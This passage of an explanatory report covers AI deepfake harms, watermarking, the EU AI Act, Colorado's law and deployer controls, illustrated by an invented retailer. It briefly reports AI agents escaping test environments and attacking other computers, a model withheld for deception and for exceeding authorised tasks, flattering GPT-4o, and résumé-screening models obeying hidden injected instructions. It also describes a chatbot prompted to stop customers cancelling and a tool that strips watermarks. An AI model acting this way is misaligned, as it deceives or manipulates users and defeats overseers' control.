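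Several parties could have stopped the calls, but only Kramer knew the whole scheme. The software company could have refused to copy a president's voice, or required the speaker to prove his consent, for instance by reading out a random sentence. But it could not have known that the recording would go to voters two days before an election. Lingo could have checked whether the caller had the right to use the number, though it had no reason to listen to the message.

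The company that built Grok also received each request and photograph and owned the network that published the results, so it could have acted at any of those points. The users who typed the requests also did wrong, and prosecutors can pursue some of them. But prosecuting users one at a time is far too slow for a system that was producing 190 sexualised images a minute, according to the calculation in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

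Fake endorsements in advertisements are closer to the Biden calls, because the person who orders them wants to fool the audience. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some used AI to impersonate public figures and falsely suggested that those figures had profited from an investment. Meta may not have made the fakes, but it sold the advertising space, and the Commission suggests that it verify its advertisers' identities. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

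### Stopping the image before anyone sees it

An image service can intervene at three stages. The first is when a request arrives, when the model or a separate filter can refuse it. This takes few resources, but a filter that looks for particular words will miss a request that avoids them, such as one for a leotard instead of a bikini.

The service can also check the uploaded photograph and refuse, for example, to change the clothing of any real person or of anyone who could be a child. X could have gone further and let people edit only photos they had posted themselves. That would have stopped most casual abuse in replies, although a determined user could have saved a woman's photo and uploaded it again.

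In the last of the three checks, a second model scans the finished picture for nudity or sexual content before the service shows it to anyone, however innocently the user phrased the request. This is the most direct check, but it can still make many errors at a large scale. Suppose it had examined all 4.4 million of Grok's images, caught 99% of the 1.8 million that Conger and colleagues counted as sexualised, and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest. It would have let 18,000 sexualised images through and blocked 26,000 harmless ones. A service therefore needs more than one check, and a quick way for people to report the images that get through.

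None of these filters can detect whether the person in the picture has agreed to the edit. A clothes shop that lets customers try on swimwear virtually needs the same kind of edit that a harasser wants. The shop can solve this by asking the customer to take a live picture of herself, but a service that accepts any photograph from anyone has to either guess whether the person agreed or refuse the edit.

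### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

Marking an image records where it came from, so that a platform or viewer can find out later. It does not prevent anyone from making the image. There are two main methods of marking.

Signed metadata is a record attached to an image file. The software calculates a short code from the contents of the image, adds a statement such as "made with AI", and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the picture or the statement since. Content Credentials, a standard that many camera and software companies support, works this way. A forger can't fake the signature without the secret key, but anyone can make a copy without the record by taking a screenshot. A picture without a record could therefore be genuine or fake.

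An image generator can hide a watermark in the picture itself by making tiny changes to the pixels according to a secret pattern, which a detector then looks for. If the pattern has 32 bits, an unmarked photo will match each bit half the time, or about 16 in all. If the detector requires 28 matches before it reports a watermark, it will flag only about one unmarked photo in 100,000 by chance. If someone crops and compresses a marked image so that each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, the detector will still recognise the image 79% of the time. If each bit has a 20% chance of flipping, the detection rate falls to 20%. The developer could require fewer matches, but the detector would then wrongly flag more genuine photos as artificial.

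Tests show that both kinds of mark often fail in practice. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, and only in the video's description, where few people would look. The labelling failed because platforms didn't use the information they had received, not because of an attack.

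Watermarks survive ordinary reposting better, but a deliberate attack can remove them. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo built a tool that does this without needing the secret pattern or access to the detector. In *UnMarker* (2025), they report that even the most resistant type of watermark they tested was detectable in at most 43% of images afterwards. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) considered how 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and stored fingerprints would perform after failures such as stripped metadata. Only some could identify an image's origin with high confidence. One of the more reliable combinations is a watermark that points to a signed record kept elsewhere, because a platform can still recover the record if someone strips it from the file.

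### Labels under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way, and the marks must be as robust as technically feasible. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, although in a film or an obvious satire it may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). As with the ban, a private person who posts a deepfake for personal reasons is not a deployer and has no duty under the Act to label it.

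Labelling is a sensible response to deception. The New Hampshire calls would have fooled few people if they had begun with a statement that the voice was artificial. But Kramer had no reason to add one, and neither does a fraudster who buys advertisements. Against people like them, a mark is useful only if the software adds it, the user can't easily remove it, and a phone network or platform looks for it.

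A sexualised fake can harm the person it shows even when it is labelled as AI-made. Grok's sexualised images appeared under the name of a well-known chatbot, often just below the request that had produced them, so most people who saw them there must have known they were fake. One woman still wrote underneath hers that she had not given permission. The EU's legislators describe such material as sexual violence and abuse, whether or not anyone takes it for real. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through the European Parliament, says in the Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps serve to humiliate, degrade and objectify people.

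Labels can still help victims. If somebody copies a picture from X and sends it to a woman's employer, a label that survives copying can show that she never posed for it and help platforms find and delete other copies. But by then strangers have already seen the picture. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said when the ban took effect that removing such content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough". Asato has likewise asked the High Court to order xAI to prevent the images, and labelling them would not satisfy that order.

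## What deploying organisations must do and what they choose to do

The EU added nudification apps to the practices prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act, which already included some forms of manipulation. Article 5 covers only the worst conduct. Organisations that deploy AI also have duties to supervise it and to tell people about it, though some of these duties have not yet taken effect. Many organisations also follow voluntary frameworks.

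As an example, an invented retailer has shops in the Netherlands, Germany and Colorado. It uses one language model to shortlist job applicants and another to run a chatbot that talks to subscribers who want to cancel its delivery service, which costs €12 a month.

### When manipulation is illegal in the EU

Article 5 has contained two bans on manipulation since 2 February 2025. Under the broader one, according to the German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

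- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm.

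The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions in its non-binding guidelines. Despite the word "purposefully", a company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant.

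Suppose the retailer's chatbot falsely tells subscribers that they will lose their loyalty points if they cancel, and 5,000 of them stay for two more months. The retailer gains €120,000, but each subscriber loses only €24, which is unlikely to count as significant harm. EU consumer law has a lower threshold. A commercial practice need only be likely to influence an average consumer's decision, so the lie would probably be illegal anyway.

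The guidelines' examples of exploiting vulnerability include deceptive personalised offers aimed at older people and predatory loan advertisements aimed at poor neighbourhoods. Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, so a companion app that pleads with a lonely adult not to leave could be prohibited only under the broader ban. A regulator would struggle to show that keeping the user for another minute or two caused significant harm.

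A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement of them. The bans may have deterred companies, but the high threshold and the division of enforcement powers among many national authorities are at least as likely to explain the lack of announced enforcement.

### The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027

The AI Act classes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, among others, as high-risk. Deployers' duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

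| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

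A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. If the retailer installs its hiring model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may avoid these duties for years. This gives companies a reason to keep old models, even though the law is meant to promote safety.

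Article 26 contains the main duties of deployers. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, will require the retailer to:

- use the hiring model according to the vendor's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the model, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
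- suspend the model, and inform the vendor and the regulator, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights
- tell applicants that it uses the model to make or assist decisions about them

If the retailer uses AI to manage existing staff, it must also tell them and their representatives beforehand. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the maximum fine for most breaches of this kind at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People can also complain to a regulator and get an explanation of individual decisions based on such systems.

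Article 26 sets no limit on unequal results and doesn't directly require a deployer to test for them. The retailer has to monitor the model "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions from the vendor make that duty easier to satisfy.

The 2026 amendments removed one obstacle to testing. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, which an organisation may need in order to compare groups. The new Article 4a lets deployers use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, protect the sensitive data, delete it afterwards and not share it with any other party. The retailer would have to run such a test itself instead of sending its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor. Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to test.

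### Who must assess the effect on people's rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
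4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Amsterdam would have needed an assessment for Smart Check, but the retailer does not need one for its hiring model. The retailer will probably need an assessment under data protection law, which covers some of the same issues. Since the amendments, an organisation that has to do both assessments can reuse parts of one in the other.

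In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) question whether the assessment model is adequate and argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has called for clear and consistent guidance on how to do the assessments. According to Riehle (2026), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, the agency based its recommendations on interviews with developers, vendors and users of AI in fields such as employment and public benefits.

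Neither kind of study can show whether impact assessments reduce discrimination. That would require comparing similar organisations with and without assessments, or the same systems before and after one. Amsterdam's experience suggests that an assessment alone is not enough, since the city completed one and still went ahead despite welfare recipients' objections.

### Colorado keeps the notices and drops the assessments

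Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The law would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes, assess each system every year and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. The law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarises the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark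 AI Act With New Framework*.

For its Colorado shops, the retailer will have to tell applicants about the hiring model and keep records, but the law will not require it to assess the model for discrimination. This saves the retailer work, but applicants lose the part of the old law most likely to reveal unequal results. A rejected woman will learn from the notice that software was involved, and human review may correct a mistake in her case, but she will not learn from either whether the model rejects women more often than men. She can still bring a disparate impact claim under other laws if she can find the evidence.

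Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advises companies to start by identifying which of their tools the law may cover, including tools for promotion, pay and performance reviews. The law takes effect on 1 January. Companies can't yet finish preparing for it, because the attorney general has until that day to adopt rules on what they must disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

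### The FTC investigates AI companies

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their products may pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The news came a day after technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

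Two weeks later the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and demands documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

The investigation began with incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other computers, so it isn't about bias or manipulation. But its legal basis, the prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices, also applies to ordinary businesses. The request for marketing material matters to deployers because, if the retailer advertises "bias-free hiring" or "cancel in seconds", an investigator could compare the slogan with the company's own test results.

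### What the voluntary frameworks make an organisation do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, write policies and keep an inventory of systems.
- **Map:** describe what each system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
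- **Measure:** test for those problems and record the results.
- **Manage:** decide whether to go ahead, deal with the most serious risks first, and have a way to switch the system off.

A companion document from 2024, the *Generative AI Profile*, lists 12 risks of systems that produce text or images and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. One is harmful bias. Another, "human-AI configuration", includes relying too much on a system and becoming emotionally entangled with it. The retailer would find useful advice there for both of its models. But the framework doesn't specify how much risk an organisation should accept, and nobody checks whether the organisation has followed the advice.

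ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, is stricter about procedure. It describes a management system: the policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to control its AI. Senior managers must set a policy and goals. The organisation must then assess risks, including its systems' effects on individuals and society, and justify using or omitting each of the standard's 38 controls. It must also audit itself, have managers review the results and correct any problems. An outside body can certify the management system, normally for three years with a yearly check.

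A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within a stated scope. It doesn't show that any particular model is fair or honest, because the auditor certifies how the organisation works, not what the model produces. The organisation also chooses many of its own limits. If the retailer decided to tolerate selecting women at half the rate of men, recorded its reasons and followed its procedure, an auditor might object, but the standard sets no numerical limit that the retailer would have broken. The scope may also leave out the system a customer cares about. A certificate held by the hiring model's vendor would cover the vendor's work, not what the retailer does with the scores.

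### The retailer's limits

The retailer decides to follow the NIST framework without seeking a certificate. Its managers agree on a measure and a limit for each step, and on who may stop a system without asking permission. The retailer chooses the numbers itself, since none of the laws or frameworks described here supplies them.

| Step | Measure | Limit | Who may stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
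| Inventory | AI systems in use that have a named owner | All | IT director |
| Impact assessment | Listed harms that some test could detect | All | Head of compliance |
| Vendor contract | Access to records, notice of model changes, a way back to the old version | All three | Purchasing director |
| Tests of the hiring model | Lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's | At least 0.80, with an explanation for any gap that chance can't explain | Head of compliance |
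| Tests of the chatbot | Customers who have to ask twice to cancel | At most 2% | Head of compliance |
| Release | Tests passed, under limits fixed beforehand | All | Release panel |
| Human review | Deliberately wrong recommendations that recruiters catch | At least 70% | Head of compliance |
| Monitoring | The selection ratio and the share who ask twice | At least 0.80; at most 3% | Recruitment manager; customer service manager |
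| Complaints | Upheld complaints with the same cause | Fewer than three a month | Complaints manager |
| Withdrawal | Time needed to return to working without the model | Four hours | Anyone named above |

The head of compliance reports to the board, and nobody on the release panel has a sales or hiring target. Only the panel may restart a system that somebody has stopped.

### Inventory, assessment and contract

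The inventory also identifies a third system. A shop manager in Utrecht has been pasting CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asking it which candidates look promising. This breaches company policy, and under the AI Act a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its "provider" and take on the heavier duties of a developer. The original developer would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly ruled out such uses. The IT director blocks the chatbot on the shop's computers.

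The retailer uses the six headings of Article 27 for its impact assessment of both models, although the law doesn't require it to. The hiring team lists older applicants, women who have taken career breaks and people who have been on medical leave as groups the model could affect. It had planned to test only for bias by sex and ethnicity, so the head of compliance holds up the project until the team adds a test for age. The chatbot team lists customers in debt, who most need to stop paying. It also considers whether it needs a chatbot at all, and adds a button that cancels a subscription without a conversation.

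The retailer can't calculate anything without records, which the plaintiffs in the Workday case have struggled to obtain. So its purchasing director refuses to sign the contract until the vendor agrees to supply every applicant's score, give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, and keep the old version available. A large retailer can get such terms, but a small one will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract or buy from somebody else.

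### Tests and the decision to release

The retailer runs the hiring model on last year's 12,000 applications. It shortlists 1,400 of the 7,000 applicants under 40, or 20%, and 750 of the 5,000 older ones, or 15%. The ratio is

0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75,

so the model fails. The team finds that it has been giving extra credit for recent qualifications, which the shop jobs don't require. After the team corrects the instructions, the rates are 19% and 17%, a ratio of 0.89.

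That is above the limit, but a gap of two points among so many people would arise by chance only about once in 200 times, so the team has to explain it. When it compares applicants with similar shop experience, most of the gap disappears, and the head of compliance accepts the result. Another company might reasonably have kept investigating, because experience requirements can themselves be unfair.

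The form of the answer also affects how well a model assesses applicants. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with 15 experts checking the materials. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. All four models showed little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes, but their stated reasons often didn't match their decisions. A retailer should therefore be wary of giving applicants those reasons as an explanation.

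Roy and colleagues also tested an easily overlooked control, limiting who may change the screening rules. Without clear permissions, the models followed about 65% of requests from staff who had no authority to override a decision. Clear permissions, and a strict separation between instructions and applicants' text, cut this to 1%. The rate at which models followed instructions hidden in résumés fell from about 96% to below 6%. These are some of the clearest results for any control in this field, though the benefit varied between models. A rate of several per cent also still matters in a system that reads thousands of résumés.

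To test the chatbot, the retailer asks 400 volunteers to cancel a trial subscription. Under the vendor's standard prompt, which instructs the model to keep customers from leaving, 56 volunteers (14%) have to ask twice. The sales director still wants to release it before Christmas because it saves subscriptions, but the release panel refuses. A new prompt allows the chatbot to make one truthful offer, after which it must cancel, and only six volunteers (1.5%) have to ask twice. With 400 people, a chatbot with a true rate of 3% would do this well about one time in 20, so the retailer also needs to keep counting repeat requests after the release.

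OpenAI made a much bigger decision of this kind in 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

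In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o because it gave more weight to good test scores than to its testers' vague unease. The later decision shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes hold back a finished product. It is weaker evidence of how demanding the standard was, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. The retailer's panel has the same weakness, though writing down the limits before the tests makes it harder to change them afterwards.

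### Do people correct a biased model?

Recruiters at the retailer read the model's shortlist and make the final choice. Article 26 of the EU AI Act and Colorado's new law both rely on this kind of oversight, but a reviewer can simply follow the model's recommendation.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, using résumés designed to be equally good across racial groups. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that the researchers had set to favour particular groups to different degrees.

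People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, people did too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the bias even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but this effect is far too small to cancel a strong bias in the AI.

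The participants were not recruiters choosing their own colleagues. Such recruiters might take more care, or they might take less, since someone with 300 applications to read has more reason to trust a ranking. The result fits the case of the American health-risk software, where doctors' review did little to correct the low scores of Black patients. The same participants chose fairly when they worked alone, which makes this a more serious problem than ordinary carelessness. Human review of a biased system may mainly add formal approval, without correcting much of the bias.

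The retailer therefore tests its recruiters as well as its model. They score a random tenth of applications before they can see the model's recommendation, which gives the company an independent opinion to compare with the model's. Twice a year, the retailer also gives them a batch of old applications in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong. In the first trial, they catch 45% of the wrong recommendations, below the required minimum of 70%. The head of compliance suspends the model for two weeks while the retailer changes the software so that recruiters always give their own score first. After the change, they catch 74%.

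A company could instead count how often recruiters overrule the model. This is cheaper, but a low count could mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking it.

### Monitoring, complaints and withdrawal

In the seventh month, the vendor updates the hiring model. The retailer receives the promised notice but doesn't repeat its tests, because the vendor describes the change as minor. That month the model shortlists 116 of 580 younger applicants (20%) and 60 of 420 older ones (14.3%), a ratio of 0.71.

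A gap this large would occur by chance in about one month in 50. The recruitment manager switches the model off the same afternoon, before she knows whether chance explains the gap, and the shops go back to reading applications themselves. A false alarm would mean a few weeks of inconvenience for the retailer, but if the model is biased, each further week of using it would add more people with a possible claim against the company.

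Switching the model off doesn't help the 824 people it has already rejected that month, so recruiters read their applications again without the model's scores and invite 31 of them to interviews. The retailer also tells the vendor, which may have other customers with the same problem. The vendor restores the old version, and the panel allows the retailer to restart the model only after a new test. In the meantime, the shops' own choices go through the same calculation, because returning to human judgement doesn't guarantee fairness, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers.

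No applicant had complained, but rejected applicants seldom have anything to compare their results with. Complaints are much more useful for the chatbot, because a customer knows when she has had to ask twice to cancel. In the ninth month, three subscribers complain that the chatbot told them about a nonexistent cancellation fee. The complaints manager stops the chatbot, and the cancel button then works as intended. The monthly figures would not have revealed the false claim because they only count repeated requests.

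Smaller organisations often lack such arrangements even when they have policies. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. It recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what record is kept. It also finds that companies have general data retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

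### The cost to small deployers

The retailer can afford a head of compliance, but a garden centre that hires four people a year can't. The garden centre also has too few applicants to calculate a meaningful selection ratio. Critics of the AI Act argue that such rules burden small companies most, because much of the paperwork costs the same whether a system processes 40 applications or 40,000.

EU legislators have largely accepted this. In the 2026 amendments, they acknowledge that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected". Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support that knowledge. The EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire for impact assessments, and small developers can use simplified technical documents. The biggest concession was the postponement, which helps large companies as much as small ones and leaves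 job applicants without the new protections for another 16 months.

Someone better able to pay can also cover most of the cost. A vendor with a thousand small customers can test its model on all their applicants together and give each customer the results, although a problem at one employer may not show up in the pooled figures. The garden centre can do the inexpensive things itself. It can turn off automatic rejection, tell applicants about the tool and read every application, which takes an afternoon for 40 people. It probably doesn't need a hiring model at that size. A small subscription business can add a cancel button, which costs less than a chatbot.

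This reply is less convincing for a small company that makes serious decisions about many people, such as a lender with 20 staff. A bad model can harm its customers as much as a large bank's customers, so the company's small size justifies help and simpler forms, but not an exemption from checks.

### Compliance on paper

A more damaging criticism is that organisations can do everything the rules require without changing how they treat anyone. Article 26 of the AI Act sets no limit on unequal results, an ISO certificate doesn't certify a model, and employers in New York City can decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers their tools. Similarly, the AI Act exempts some systems in the listed fields if they don't pose a significant risk, and the developer is the first to judge that risk. FRA wants regulators to apply this exemption narrowly and monitor how companies use it.

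Defenders of these rules reply that documents are valuable even when the company that wrote them is insincere. A record showing that a system failed a test a week before its release is strong evidence that the company knew about the problem. The FTC has subpoenaed such records. Logs can also let a court or regulator reconstruct what happened to an applicant long after she was rejected. However, because these records can be used against it, a cautious company has a reason to write down as little as possible.

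Rules could reduce that incentive by requiring a few figures instead of long descriptions. A company might report the number of applicants and the selection rate in each group for a hiring tool, or how many customers had to ask twice to cancel for a chatbot. Such figures are easier to check than an impact assessment and harder to pad, although a company can optimise whatever it has to report.

Even where no such rules apply, an outsider can ask an organisation when one of its controls last delayed, changed or stopped a system. The retailer could produce the chatbot's failed test, the recruiters' score of 45% and the date the recruitment manager switched off the hiring model. An organisation that can produce only policies may have been lucky enough to have had no faulty systems, but it has no evidence that anyone would stop a faulty one.
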